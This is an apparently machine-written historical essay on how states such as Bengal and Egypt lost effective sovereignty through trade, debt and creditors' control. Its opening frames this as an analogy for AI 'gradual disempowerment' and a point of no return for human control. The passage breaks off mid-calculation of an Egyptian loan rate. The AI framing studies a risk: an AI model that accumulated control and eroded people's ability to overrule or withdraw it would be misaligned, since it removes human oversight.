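# How prosperous states lost sovereignty through trade and debt, and what this suggests about AI

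## What it means for a state to lose sovereignty while its economy grows

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, several states, including Bengal, Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Hawaii, lost control of their taxes, budgets or laws to outsiders while their foreign trade was growing. In each, a local ruler kept the throne for years after outsiders began making decisions that had belonged to the government. Such a loss is hard to see from the usual signs of a country's success, like export figures, which do not show who sets the export duty.

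A similar worry about artificial intelligence is that a society could grow richer as it came to rely on AI systems for production, administration and much of its decision-making, but lose the ability to overrule or withdraw those systems before anyone saw any harm. Researchers call one version of this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step and humans lose influence without a sudden seizure of power. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used European colonial expansion as a precedent for the idea that a point of no return, after which those losing control can't realistically regain it, might come before economic growth speeds up. He also warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

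### Formal and effective sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory, and most later definitions are variants of this one. The phrase covers both a right and a power, and a state can keep the right after losing the power. Formal sovereignty is a state's recognised legal title to govern its territory. Effective sovereignty is a government's actual ability to set taxes, spending, law and policy, and to refuse outsiders.

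The political scientist Stephen Krasner has divided the idea more finely. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four meanings of the word:

- recognition by other states;
- the exclusion of outside authority from a state's domestic affairs, which he calls Vattelian sovereignty after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel;
- the authority of a state's own institutions, and their ability to regulate what people do;
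- control over what crosses the border.

Formal sovereignty is roughly the first item on Krasner's list, and effective sovereignty draws on the rest. Krasner mainly argues that a state can have some of these without the others. The eastern European states of the Cold War were fully recognised while the Soviet Union shaped their institutions from within. Taiwan, by contrast, has a working government that most states do not recognise.

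A weak government is also different from one under outside control. *Pervasive Not Perverse* (Krasner 1997) uses the example of Prohibition, when the United States government had clear authority to ban alcohol but failed for more than a decade to enforce the ban. No foreigner prevented enforcement, so the government had not lost any authority to anyone. The same is true of a government that cannot collect a tax because its collectors are few or corrupt. But if it cannot collect the tax because a committee of foreign lenders holds it, the government has lost part of its effective sovereignty.

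Three questions help test whether a state is still sovereign. Can the government set or change a tax without an outsider's permission? Can it dismiss an official, even one a foreign power wants to keep? Can it refuse a treaty, or let one lapse, without a penalty so heavy that no government would risk it? The answers must reflect what the government can do in practice, since a legal right counts for little if no minister dares to use it.

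In 1897 Greece lost a war with the Ottoman Empire and could pay neither its foreign debt nor the indemnity that the victor demanded. To get new loans, it accepted a control commission with one member from each of the major powers. According to Krasner, the commission chose which revenues it would control. It took those from the state monopolies on salt, petroleum, matches, playing cards and cigarette paper, along with the tobacco duties and the customs of Piraeus, the port of Athens. Disagreements between the commission and Greek agencies went to binding arbitration. Greece still had its own ministers, army and parliament, so one member of parliament's claim that the arrangement suspended the country's independence seems too strong. But the Greek government no longer controlled a large part of its revenue.

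Effective sovereignty therefore comes in degrees, and very few states have ever had all of it. In a 1997 article, Krasner calls almost every state a semi-sovereign. If he is right, an outside say in a country's affairs is too common to be strong evidence that the country has lost its sovereignty. The more important questions are how much of the government's business the outsider controls and whether the government can still end the arrangement.

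### Economic entanglement

Economic entanglement is reliance on an outside party for trade, credit or administration that would be damaging to end. Most trade does not create this kind of reliance. If a merchant in one country stops buying and the seller finds another customer within the season, neither has much power over the other.

A dominant state can gain a hold over its trading partners by arranging its trade so that a disruption hurts them more than itself. The economist Albert Hirschman set out this idea in a 1945 book, which Eichengreen credits with founding the field now known as geoeconomics. In *International Power*, Yang and Liu (2025) measure a version of this power as the difference between two countries' dependence on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily replace. They applied the measure to pairs of countries over the past 20 years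 and found that a rise in one country's power over another led to more negotiation between the two. They also found that governments that expected a quarrel adjusted their trade beforehand to gain more of this power. Their measure covers only imports, but a country can depend just as heavily on a single buyer or lender.

In those results, the weaker country enters negotiations but can still refuse to sign an agreement. So entanglement is not yet a loss of sovereignty, though it makes refusing more damaging.

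An army can remove a government that has never borrowed or exported anything. In practice, conquest and economic entanglement often went together, and historians disagree about which contributed more to the loss of sovereignty.

Voluntary delegation is harder to distinguish from entanglement. The members of the European Union have accepted a common court and majority voting, and they cannot act independently at the World Trade Organization. A member state would fail the tax question above, since it cannot set its own tariff on foreign goods. Yet, as *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again* (Krasner, 2013) observed, nobody disputes that these are recognised states, and they gave up their autonomy by choice. They also vote on the common rules and have a legal right to leave, which Britain used in 2020, though leaving was expensive. The boundary between delegation and entanglement depends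 on the cost of withdrawal, which can rise for years without anyone signing a new agreement.

Krasner argues that rulers of debtor states accept limits on their sovereignty so they can borrow at lower interest. A lender cannot take a sovereign state before an ordinary court or seize its collateral, so it charges high interest to cover the risk. The ruler can lower the rate by giving the lender more security, such as the revenue from a specific tax or a seat on a supervisory board. Krasner classes such a deal as a contract, meaning that at least one side gains and neither loses. He contrasts it with coercion, in which a stronger state makes a weaker one worse off through threats, and with imposition, in which the weaker state has no choice but to comply.

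The classification has a weakness when applied to these deals. It requires only that the rulers expect to gain, and the people who will pay the tax do not sign. As Krasner acknowledges, a stronger power can also make refusal more painful before the talks begin, and then even a bad agreement looks like an improvement. In this way a state may move from contract to imposition over a few decades while signing most of the agreements itself.

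### Informal empire

Historians call the condition that can result informal empire, meaning control of a country's policy by a foreign power that does not annex it. The phrase is older, but the British historians Gallagher and Robinson gave it its present meaning in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953). They argued against the view that Britain lost interest in empire in the mid-nineteenth century and regained it after about 1880. That view, they wrote, came from counting only colonies, which was like judging an iceberg by the part above the water. By 1880 Britain had built up an estimated £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire.

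In Gallagher and Robinson's account, British governments wanted secure conditions for trade and preferred to get them cheaply. The usual first step was a treaty of free trade and friendship, which a weaker state might sign willingly or under pressure. In 1810 the Portuguese court, which the British navy had carried to Brazil out of Napoleon's reach, signed one that let British goods into Brazil at a lower tariff than Portuguese goods. The treaty described its obligations as "perpetual and immutable". Trade and investment followed such treaties. Once enough local people depended on that trade for their living, they normally worked in local politics to protect it, and the British government had less need to intervene. Britain turned to annexation where this failed, because the local government had collapsed or a rival power was moving in. Gallagher and Robinson summed up the policy as "trade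 with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". They regarded the difference between formal and informal empire as one of degree.

They did not think trade led to control everywhere. British business made the cotton-growing American South into something like a colonial economy, and investors hoped to do the same in the Midwest. But the United States was too strong politically for this to go further, and its industrial regions won protective tariffs against the wishes of those who depended on trade with Britain. How far a country kept its independence depended partly on the strength of its institutions and on whether its rulers were willing to cooperate with Britain.

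The standard objection to the concept of informal empire is that it is too broad. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022), a history of the term, traces decades of complaints that Gallagher and Robinson had applied one word to a great variety of relationships. Argentina is the usual test case. British capital was present throughout its economy, but its leaders had sought that capital for their own reasons, and the historian Harry Ferns concluded that Britain was not guilty of imperialism there if the word means control through political power.

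Dean (1976), in *British Informal Empire*, proposed a stricter standard. Under it, the stronger state must use pressure beyond that of the market, the weaker government must yield, to its own country's disadvantage, and some people in the stronger state must profit. Dean applied this standard to China and judged the claims made for informal empire "extravagant".

The objection is a good one as far as influence goes. A government that courts foreign railway companies but could still turn them away is entangled at most, and the term is more useful if it applies only where outsiders control policy. But Dean's requirement of disadvantage makes harm part of the definition, so a country that grew richer under foreign direction might not count as having lost anything. The definition should leave open whether harm came with control, came later or fell only on some people, so that this can be checked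 against the record in each case.

### The capitulations

Foreigners had a special legal status in the Ottoman Empire, including Egypt, which was formally an Ottoman province, long before the loans of the nineteenth century. Treaties called capitulations exempted them from many local courts and taxes. The name comes from the Latin *capitula*, the headings that divided the documents, and has nothing to do with surrender. Sultans began granting capitulations to European trading nations when the empire was at its strongest, to attract merchants. A French or English trader could have his own consul hear his disputes with fellow countrymen, and he paid customs duty at a low agreed rate.

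The privileges began as a sultan's favour, but they stayed in force as the balance of power shifted, and European governments came to treat them as a right the sultan could not withdraw. In 1907 the Ottoman government needed the European powers' agreement to raise its own customs duties, because treaties capped them, according to The Globalist's *Turkey's Financial Crisis* (2002), an extract from one of Krasner's books. The empire therefore failed the first question of the test, even though it was a recognised state with an army and an emperor.

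Britain and other powers imposed a similar regime on China through war and diplomatic pressure. Dean describes a customs service, led largely by Britons, that collected duties at rates fixed by treaty, so China could not set a protective tariff. Foreign consuls had jurisdiction over their own nationals, and from 1864 foreign assessors sat beside the Chinese magistrate in a mixed court at Shanghai. Even Dean's sceptical account therefore shows a clear loss of effective sovereignty over tariffs and courts, whatever one calls the regime as a whole.

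### Prosperity, and the four cases

Prosperity here means growth in trade, revenue or output, regardless of who received the gains. Investors in Indian railways were guaranteed a five per cent return from Indian revenues. Gallagher and Robinson quote a British official who remarked that it made no difference to these investors whether their funds turned into bricks and mortar or went into the Hooghly river. The railways counted as growth, but Indian taxpayers carried the risk. Growth in trade can also hide growth in debt. Gallagher and Robinson note that Argentina's exports doubled in the 1880s while its foreign debt increased sevenfold.

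The table outlines the four cases. The dates show when most of the control passed, though in each case the process began earlier.

| State | Dates | Main export | Route by which control passed | Final legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 1757–1772 | Cotton and silk textiles | After victories in battle, the English East India Company obtained the diwani, the right to collect the province's revenue (1765) | Part of British India, under the Company until 1858 and then the Crown |
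| Egypt | 1862–1882 | Raw cotton | Foreign loans, then supervision by creditors from 1876, then British occupation | Ottoman province until 1914, British protectorate until 1922, then independent with British reservations |
| Ottoman Empire | 1854–1881 | Farm goods such as tobacco, raisins and raw silk | Foreign loans, default in 1875, then transfer of named taxes to a creditors' administration | Recognised sovereign state until the end of the sultanate in 1922 |
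| Hawaii | 1875–1898 | Sugar | Duty-free access to the American market, then the overthrow of the monarchy in 1893 | American territory after annexation in 1898 |

The outcomes in the last column vary widely. Hawaii ceased to be an independent state within a generation of its trade treaty. The Ottoman Empire's creditors never annexed it, and they had good reason to preserve it because its government owed the debt. In Bengal, the Company collected taxes in the name of the Mughal emperor, and the nawab, the province's hereditary governor, kept his title for more than a century after his office had lost its power.

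## Bengal: a trading company becomes the tax collector

In 1700 the English East India Company, a London corporation trading under a royal charter, was one of several foreign buyers of cloth in Bengal. By 1772 it collected Bengal's taxes and commanded the army that defended the province. For most of that period, it acted under permissions and titles that Mughal rulers had granted.

### Cloth for silver

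Bengal belonged to the Mughal Empire, but in the early eighteenth century its nawab governed with little direction from the emperor in Delhi. Bengal's weavers made fine cottons and silks, which came into fashion in Europe in the last quarter of the seventeenth century. The economic historian Om Prakash, in *From market-determined to coercion-based*, estimates that Bengal supplied about 40 per cent of the cargo that the English and Dutch companies shipped from Asia to Europe around 1700. By 1680 the English Company was spending about £150,000 a year on Bengal goods. Its annual spending rose to £278,593 in 1717 and £363,979 in 1729, according to Bhattacharya (1954), a history of the Company's business in the province.

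The Company had little but silver to offer, since few people in Bengal wanted English manufactures. India mined almost no precious metals of its own, and its coinage depended on imports of them. In *Textile Manufacturing and Trade Without and With Coercion*, Prakash writes that the European companies paid overwhelmingly in precious metals, so most of the £363,979 the Company spent in 1729 must have reached Bengal as treasure. In July 1717 the Company sent twenty chests of treasure from Calcutta to Kasimbazar, the silk market near the nawab's capital at Murshidabad.

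This trade gave the Company no special power over the people it bought from. European demand grew faster than supply, so merchants and weavers could sell to whoever paid best. Dutch traders complained in 1700 that with so many buyers, no one could force the weavers to accept a price. The government welcomed the Europeans because they brought silver and business. Prakash describes a balance in which the Europeans were stronger at sea but almost defenceless on land.

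The English had already tried to upset that balance. In 1686 they went to war with the Mughals, hoping to gain a fortified base near the mouth of the Ganges, and had to abandon their trading post at Hugli. The next year, the Company's directors in London wrote of laying the foundation for a "sure English dominion in India". The Company returned to Bengal when peace came in 1690, after asking the emperor's pardon.

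During a rebellion in 1696, the Company got permission to fortify its settlement, and in 1698 it bought the right to collect the land revenue of Calcutta and two neighbouring villages. It became a minor tax collector under the Mughals almost seventy years before it received the revenue of the whole province. Indian merchants and artisans moved to Calcutta in large numbers. In *The Origins of British Empire in India* (1996), the British historian P. J. Marshall reports that Europeans put the town's population at over 100,000 by the mid-eighteenth century. He thinks this figure is far too high, but argues that a fast-growing town whose wealth lay beyond the nawab's reach was an obvious challenge to the nawab's authority.

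### The grant of 1717 and the trade passes

Since 1651 the Company had had permission to trade in Bengal for a fixed 3,000 rupees a year instead of customs duty. Provincial officials often ignored this permission or demanded presents to honour it, so the Company sought a clear order from the emperor. In 1715 an embassy led by one of its traders, John Surman, arrived in Delhi with presents worth about £30,000. The embassy's surgeon cured the emperor Farrukhsiyar of a serious illness, which helped the Company's case.

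The resulting imperial order, the farman of 1717, confirmed duty-free trade in Bengal for the same 3,000 rupees. It also allowed the Company to acquire the revenue rights of thirty-eight more villages around Calcutta, with the consent of the province's revenue minister. According to *Farrukh Siyar's Farman*, an entry in Banglapedia, the encyclopedia of Bangladesh, the emperor's chief minister issued an instruction that added further privileges. The most important allowed the head of a Company trading post to issue a dastak, a pass that let goods through the customs houses without inspection.

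The nawab lost more revenue under the fixed payment as trade grew. The payment came to £375 at the usual rate of eight rupees to the pound. Officials in the 1680s had wanted a 3.5 per cent duty on the Company's goods, which would have yielded about £9,750 on its purchases in 1717 alone.

The nawab of the time, Murshid Quli Khan, could still block the parts of the emperor's grant he most disliked. He refused to let the Company coin silver at his mint, which would have cut into the profits of the Jagat Seth banking house. He also persuaded local landholders not to sell the Company the thirty-eight villages, but its brokers and dependants bought most of them instead.

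He found the passes harder to control. They covered only the Company's own goods, but its employees also used them to avoid duty on their private trade. Islam's *Dastak* adds that the Company sold passes at high prices to other European traders and to Indian merchants. The nawab lost duty on every cargo that travelled this way. Indian merchants who still paid duty could not match the prices of those who did not, so he also risked losing the trade he could still tax.

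The abuse grew because private trade was growing. Marshall notes that the Company's own exports stayed near their 1720s volume, while its employees and other British residents took over much of India's most profitable shipping. In Bengal they also moved into trade between inland towns. They had brought little money from Britain and relied heavily on loans from Indians.

A dispute in 1727 shows how each side could put pressure on the other. The nawab's officers imprisoned and whipped the Company's agent at court over a demand for 44,000 rupees in rent on the Calcutta villages. The Company responded by stopping local boats on the river below Fort William, its fortress at Calcutta. Merchants and ship captains complained to the nawab that the blockade would ruin them, and the head of the Jagat Seth house arranged a settlement. The Company paid 20,000 rupees, and the prisoners went free.

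Later that year, under a new nawab, Shuja Khan, officials seized salt that English merchants were carrying to Patna. The government said the farman covered only goods entering or leaving the country. It argued that if the English also traded inland without paying duty, they would undersell everyone else and take over the whole province's trade. The Council in Calcutta told its merchants to stop sending salt with the Patna fleet, but maintained that it had not violated the farman. Bhattacharya thinks the two sides then routinely accused each other but never broke off relations permanently. The nawab could still seize goods and punish agents, but only at some risk to his own merchants' trade.

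### Calcutta and Plassey, 1756–1757

Siraj-ud-Daula, who became nawab in April 1756, was less willing to accept the arrangement. Banglapedia's *Palashi, The Battle of*, by K. M. Mohsin and Sushil Chaudhury, lists his three complaints. The Company had strengthened its fort without permission, its employees were misusing the passes for illegal private trade, and it was sheltering subjects he wanted returned. After the governor of Calcutta rudely dismissed his envoy, the nawab took the trading post at Kasimbazar and then Calcutta.

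His predecessors had usually brought the Company to terms with less force. But the Company now had an army elsewhere in India. Before the 1740s it had kept only a few hundred soldiers at each of its main settlements. Then war with the French in the south brought royal regiments from Britain, and the Company began to train large numbers of sepoys, Indian soldiers under European officers. Its council at Madras could therefore send an expedition to Bengal under Robert Clive and Admiral Charles Watson. In October 1756 the council instructed the expedition to recover Calcutta and obtain compensation, and also recommended joining with anyone in Bengal who disliked the nawab's government or had a claim to his position.

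Clive and Watson retook Calcutta in January 1757, and the nawab signed a treaty. In March the British captured the French settlement at Chandernagore, which deprived the nawab of his most likely European ally. By April, Company agents at Murshidabad were discussing his removal with discontented courtiers. On 23 April the Select Committee, the small group directing the Company's policy in Calcutta, adopted a coup as its official plan. The agreed replacement was Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's leading generals, who signed an agreement with the Company on 5 June.

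The plotters did not trust each other. William Watts, the Company's agent at court, expected the Indian conspirators only to "stand neutral, and wait the event of a battle". The nawab learned of the plot but made peace with Mir Jafar, who swore on the Koran to fight for him. Clive began his march on 13 June with little more than promises. A few days later he wrote to Calcutta for instructions in case Mir Jafar gave no help.

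The armies met on 23 June at Plassey, a village that the National Army Museum places about 100 miles north of Calcutta. Clive had about 2,000 sepoys and 900 Europeans. About two-thirds of the nawab's much larger army, under Mir Jafar and two other commanders, stood by and watched. The rest fought well enough that Clive reportedly considered withdrawing after dark. In mid-afternoon a cannonball killed Mir Mardan, a loyal commander, and the shaken nawab asked Mir Jafar for help. Mir Jafar advised him to stop fighting until morning, then sent word of this to Clive. The British attacked as the nawab's troops turned back, and by five o'clock the battle was over.

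### From Plassey to Buxar

Mir Jafar became nawab and had to reward the people who had installed him. The British army and navy each received about £275,000 to distribute, and Clive and other commanders also received large personal payments. The Company took over the defence of Bengal in return for a growing share of its revenue.

Indian rulers often hired troops and paid for them with revenue grants, and Marshall describes the British in these years as contractors who first supplied soldiers and then collected taxes. But Mir Jafar had no other army strong enough to protect him, so he could not dismiss the British. In 1760 the Company deposed him and replaced him with Mir Qasim.

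Mir Qasim tried to recover control and abolished inland duties for everyone, so that Indian merchants would no longer be at a disadvantage. War followed, and the Company deposed him in 1763. He then allied with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, and the ruler of Awadh, a large state to the west. On 23 October 1764 a Company force of 5,300 sepoys and 850 Europeans, with 20 field guns, defeated all three at Buxar after very hard fighting.

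The directors in London planned neither victory. By the 1750s they were telling their employees to avoid Indian politics and acquire no territory, because they expected the costs to exceed any gain in trade. But their letters took months to arrive, and the men in India often ignored them. These men usually had limited aims, such as winning trading concessions, revenue grants or payments for themselves. Clive raised the idea of ruling Bengal in a letter to the British minister William Pitt in January 1759. But according to Marshall, Clive did not seriously plan to take the whole province until 1765, when he knew the nawab's government had collapsed.

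### The diwani and dual government

The legal form for doing so already existed. The Mughals had traditionally split authority in each province between two officers, so that each would check the other. The nazim handled defence, order and justice, and the diwan collected revenue and sent the emperor his share. In Bengal the nawabs had taken control of both offices earlier in the century. Clive proposed to separate them again and make the Company diwan.

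Shah Alam had lost his capital and had received no tribute from Bengal for years. On 12 August 1765 he granted the Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out that he controlled none of these provinces. Bengal and Bihar had been independent since the 1740s, and the Marathas, a rival Indian power, held Orissa. The Company already had the military power to collect the revenue of Bengal and Bihar, and the emperor's grant added the legal right to do so.

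In September the Company made a second agreement, with the new nawab, Najm-ud-Daula, who was still a minor. The Company would pay him 5.3 million rupees a year for his household and government, and would keep whatever revenue remained after the agreed payments. Banglapedia's *Diwani* gives both sums, which together came to just under £1 million at eight rupees to the pound. Marshall puts the total revenue at about £3 million, so the Company kept roughly two-thirds, out of which it had to pay for tax collection and its army.

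Clive preferred not to govern openly. Under what was called the dual government, he appointed an Indian official, Muhammad Reza Khan, as deputy both to the nawab, who was nazim, and to the Company, which was diwan. The nawab was still formally responsible for keeping the peace, administering justice and directing the defence of the province, but he lived on an allowance, his soldiers could not oppose the Company's, and his deputy also worked for the Company.

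Marshall (1988), in *The new regime*, calls the nawab's independence "a fiction preserved by the Company for its own convenience", useful in its dealings with other Europeans. Under the tests of sovereignty described earlier, the nawab could no longer set a tax, remove an official the Company wanted to keep, or refuse the Company a treaty. He kept his title, his court and the formal duty to govern some 20 million people.

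### Taxes in place of silver

The diwani also changed how the Company paid for its exports. Before, it had brought silver from Europe to buy cloth. Now it could buy the cloth with taxes collected in Bengal, so it stopped importing silver for that purpose. Weavers and merchants still received rupees, but the money came from other people in the province, and Bengal received no payment from Europe for the goods shipped there.

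According to the Committee of Secrecy's *Third Report*, which went to the British Parliament in 1773, each of the Company's main settlements first used its revenue to cover its civil and military costs. Some of the revenue went to other settlements and to China. The balance was available to buy goods for export, which the Company called its "investment". By 1783 this practice was called the "revenue investment", and a House of Commons report printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke* included a section on its effects.

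Prakash's figures for the Company's exports from Asia to Europe show the scale. The table gives them in pounds, converted at 12 Dutch guilders to the pound and rounded. The last column multiplies each total by India's share.

| Years | Average exports from Asia per year | Share from India | Value from India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1668–70 | £117,000 | 76% | £89,000 |
| 1698–1700 | £367,000 | 95% | £348,000 |
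| 1738–40 | £633,000 | 84% | £532,000 |
| 1758–60 | £692,000 | 66% | £457,000 |
| 1777–79 | £1,925,000 | 78% | £1,502,000 |

Exports from India more than tripled between the last two periods. Bengal alone supplied 54 per cent of the Asian total in 1777–79, or about £1.04 million a year, compared with roughly £154,000 around 1700. In 1700, larger exports brought more silver into the province, but by the late 1770s they meant that more of its tax revenue was leaving as cloth. Export figures alone therefore overstate how well Bengal was doing.

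Britain came to depend on the arrangement too. Taxes from Bengal paid for the trade and for the army that protected it and enforced tax collection. Even in 1756 the directors had told a minister that the government earned four times as much from duties on Asian goods as the Company's shareholders received in dividends. By 1773 the government could not easily afford to give up conquests it had never asked for, and people in Britain were saying that the loss of India would cause "a national bankruptcy".

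### Direct rule in 1772

The dual government worked fairly well while Clive was there to support Reza Khan. After he left in 1767, Company officials used private trade to plunder the province, and famine struck in 1769–70. The Company was also losing money. In 1772 its directors resolved to "stand forth as diwan", which meant collecting the revenue openly in the Company's name. The governor, Warren Hastings, dismissed Reza Khan and took over the administration.

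Daily government changed less than this suggests. The main change in 1772 was that the Company stopped pretending to act for the nawab in revenue matters. It still collected revenue as the nawabs had, through large landholders and contractors who bid for the right to collect it, and Indian bankers still lent money against the expected receipts. British officials and legal ideas began to have a strong influence only with Governor-General Lord Cornwallis's reforms, around 1790.

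### What historians dispute

Historians agree on most of these events but disagree about what made them possible. Marshall and the Cambridge historian C. A. Bayly stress the interests that European trade had created among Indian merchants, bankers and officials. Bayly wrote that Indian capital and expertise "was drawn inexorably into partnership with the alien invader". Chaudhury, who taught at Calcutta University, saw this argument as a way of excusing conquest. *A Historian and his Times* (2019), Marshall's obituary of his friend, summarises Chaudhury's view that the British were outsiders who took power through an armed coup and then ruined a healthy economy.

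Marshall's evidence for shared interests includes Calcutta's growth and the Indian loans that financed British private trade. He and Bayly also draw on studies of the states that replaced Mughal rule. These states collected taxes in cash through contractors and borrowed from bankers, so a foreign company with soldiers and credit could take part in their politics and later take over the same system. The river blockade of 1727, when local merchants pressed the nawab to settle, fits their account. Bhattacharya had gone further in 1954, arguing that Bengal's economy became so dependent on the Company that the region's leading merchants sided with the English when they had to choose.

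Chaudhury thought this exaggerated the size of European trade. *The Asian merchants and companies in Bengal's export trade, circa mid-eighteenth century* (Chaudhury and Morineau 1999) challenges the common assumption that the European companies were Bengal's main exporters and its main source of silver. If Asian merchants exported a great deal too, there is less reason to think that the province's wealthy classes had tied their fortunes to the British. In *Trade, Bullion and Conquest* (1991), Chaudhury drew on Dutch company archives as well as English records to argue that Bengal's export trade was thriving too much for there to have been an economic crisis before Plassey. His doctoral thesis (Chaudhuri 1969), on an earlier period, found that Bengal merchants kept their own credit and influence even when they worked closely with the Company.

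The size of the European share is hard to settle, and Marshall calls the question contentious. Prakash observes that the companies' purchases are known in great detail, while information on Asian merchants is scattered and casual. As Chaudhury complained, this makes Asian trade easy to overlook, but it also makes any figure for the total uncertain, including Chaudhury's own.

Chaudhury has better evidence than Marshall about who began the plot of 1757. In an earlier book, Marshall described a party of malcontents, led by the Jagat Seths, who were ready to use British power for their own ends. Chaudhury answered with the conspirators' letters. On 9 April Luke Scrafton, a Company official, was already urging a fixed plan and imagining "a nawab devoted to them". Watts later told his father that he had been the one to approach Mir Jafar. Clive also knew of a plan to conquer Bengal that a Colonel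 Scott had drawn up in 1752. *The Road to Plassey*, The Daily Star's extract from a paper Chaudhury gave in 1998, includes letters in which Clive considered other Indian allies in case Mir Jafar failed him.

But the same letters show how much Clive wanted an ally. He told the Select Committee that he would not cross the river towards the nawab's army unless Mir Jafar joined him, though he crossed after receiving a message. Chaudhury accepted that some courtiers were already plotting, and in their entry he and Mohsin call the nawab's defeat political rather than military. So the British probably started this particular plot, but they needed powerful people in Bengal who were willing to let the nawab fall.

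Chaudhury attributes the British side to the ambitions of Company employees. Using Dutch shipping lists, he argues that their private trade was in serious trouble by the early 1750s because of competition from French traders and the Armenian merchant Khwaja Wajid. Removing the nawab would protect their use of the passes, and defeating the French would eliminate a rival. Marshall describes private trade as flourishing before Plassey and booming after it. The two accounts may be compatible, since trade that had grown for decades could still have had a few bad years. Both historians call what happened "sub-imperialism", meaning expansion driven by people on the spot rather than by the government at home.

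They disagree more about what followed. Chaudhury argues that Bengal's decline began almost at once, with heavy taxes and the loss of silver imports. Marshall sees more continuity in the early years, because the Company ruled through Indian methods and partners. Yet he concedes that even then Bengal "had become a British possession", and that its new rulers would sooner or later have to serve British interests.

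## Egypt's cotton boom and the loans that followed

Egypt's rulers pledged their tax revenue to foreign lenders, one loan at a time, years before a foreign army arrived, whereas in Bengal the East India Company took over the taxes after winning battles. Egypt's borrowing began during a cotton boom, when the value of the country's exports grew more than fivefold in five years.

An export boom can lead to debt because prices change faster than a government's commitments. When export prices are high, tax revenue rises, the government starts projects that will take years to finish, and lenders treat current revenue as proof that it can repay. The loans require fixed payments for fifteen or thirty years, but the export price may fall within a season. If the government borrows again to cover the gap, it gets worse terms because lenders can see that it needs the money.

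### Cotton and the American Civil War

Egypt was an Ottoman province, but its hereditary governors largely ran it themselves. Since the 1820s it had exported long-staple cotton, which makes stronger, finer thread than shorter kinds. When civil war cut off American supplies in 1861, European mills bid for what remained. The price of Egyptian cotton rose from $12 a kantar (about 99 pounds) in 1859 to $45 in 1864, according to South Writ Large's *King Cotton, the Khedive, and the American Civil War*.

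The table combines export values from the historian Edward Earle with state accounts from David Landes, both reproduced in Özçelik's *Mısır Düyûn-ı Umûmiyyesi* (2023), a study of how Egypt's debt commission came about. Exports are in Turkish pounds, each worth about nine-tenths of a pound sterling, and the state's accounts are in Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than one pound sterling.

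| Year | Cotton exports (millions) | Cotton's share of all exports | State revenue (millions) | State spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1.1 | 36% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1861 | 1.4 | 38% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 1862 | 4.9 | 63% | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1863 | 9.4 | 78% | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| 1864 | 14.8 | 90% | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 1865 | 15.4 | 92% | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 1866 | – | – | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| 1867 | – | – | 4.1 | 10.9 |
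| 1868 | – | – | 5.0 | 16.6 |

Prices fell when the war ended, but Egypt went on growing cotton. The Soviet historian Lutsky (1969), in *Modern History of the Arab Countries*, put exports at 2 million cantars (the same unit) in 1865, 2 million again in 1870 after a dip, and 3 million in 1876. He put their value at five times the 1860 level in 1870 and seven and a half times in 1872, but his starting figure is well above Earle's, so the two series cannot be joined. Owen (1999), in *A Long Look at Nearly Two Centuries of Long Staple Cotton*, gives the high prices of the early 1860s as one reason cotton became a fixed part of Egyptian farming. Egypt had no power over those prices, which Saleh (2024), in *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, treats as set abroad even though Egypt quadrupled its cotton exports by 1865.

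Ismail became governor in January 1863, in the middle of the boom, and later obtained the grander title of khedive. In his first speech to the foreign consuls, he promised order, economy and a fixed personal allowance that he would never exceed. But he wanted railways, canals, sugar factories, a more European Cairo and more independence from the sultan, for which he paid heavily in Constantinople. State spending in his first year was more than twice revenue.

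Merchants and bankers came to Alexandria to buy the cotton crop, finance its sale and import machinery, and some were soon arranging loans for the government. Four large companies opened in the first two years of Ismail's rule, including the Anglo-Egyptian Bank, which lent to him in 1865.

### What the loans cost

A government that sells bonds promises to repay their nominal value, the amount printed on them. Investors pay the issue price, which may be lower. Shaw's *Egyptian finances in the nineteenth century* gives the example of a later Egyptian loan, from 1879, whose bonds sold at 73 per cent of their nominal value. For each £100 bond, the borrower receives at most £73, less the bankers' commission, but pays interest on £100 and eventually repays £100.

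Lenders also asked for pledged revenue, meaning a specific tax or other income promised to them as security. Such a pledge could lower the interest rate, as in Krasner's account of debtor states, but the government could no longer spend that income freely and had less to offer the next lender.

Ismail's predecessor, Said, took out the first foreign loan in 1862, for a nominal £3.3 million at 7 per cent. Ismail took out seven more. In the table, the sums are from Özçelik and the interest rates from The Victorian Web, which reprints an article from the ninth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Most details of the loans' security come from Lutsky.

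| Year | Lender or arranger | Nominal sum (£m) | Cash received (£m) | Cash per £100 owed | Stated interest | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | Frühling and Göschen | 5.70 | 4.86 | £85 | 7% | Revenues of three Delta provinces |
| 1865 | Anglo-Egyptian Bank | 3.39 | 2.75 | £81 | 9% | Ismail's estates |
| 1866 | Frühling and Göschen | 3.00 | 2.64 | £88 | 7% | Existing railways |
| 1867 | Imperial Ottoman Bank | 2.08 | 1.70 | £82 | 9% | Ismail's estates |
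| 1868 | Oppenheim | 11.89 | 7.19 | £60 | 7% | State revenue |
| 1870 | Bischoffsheim | 7.14 | 5.00 | £70 | 7% | Ismail's estates |
| 1873 | Oppenheim | 32.00 | 19.97 | £62 | 7% | State revenue |

Ismail received £44.1 million from the loans but owed £65.2 million. The stated interest rate was no higher in 1873 than in 1864, but he received over a quarter less cash for each £100 of debt.

The loan of 1868 shows how much the stated rate left out. Egypt was to pay £953,328 a year for thirty years, which covered the 7 per cent interest and about 1 per cent towards repaying the principal. The interest alone was £832,300, or 11.6 per cent of the £7,193,334 that Egypt actually received. It also had to repay £4.7 million that it had never had. The true rate is the value of *i* at which the thirty payments, discounted back to the start, equal the cash received:

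7,193,334 = 953,328 × [1 − (1 + *i*)^−30] / *i*

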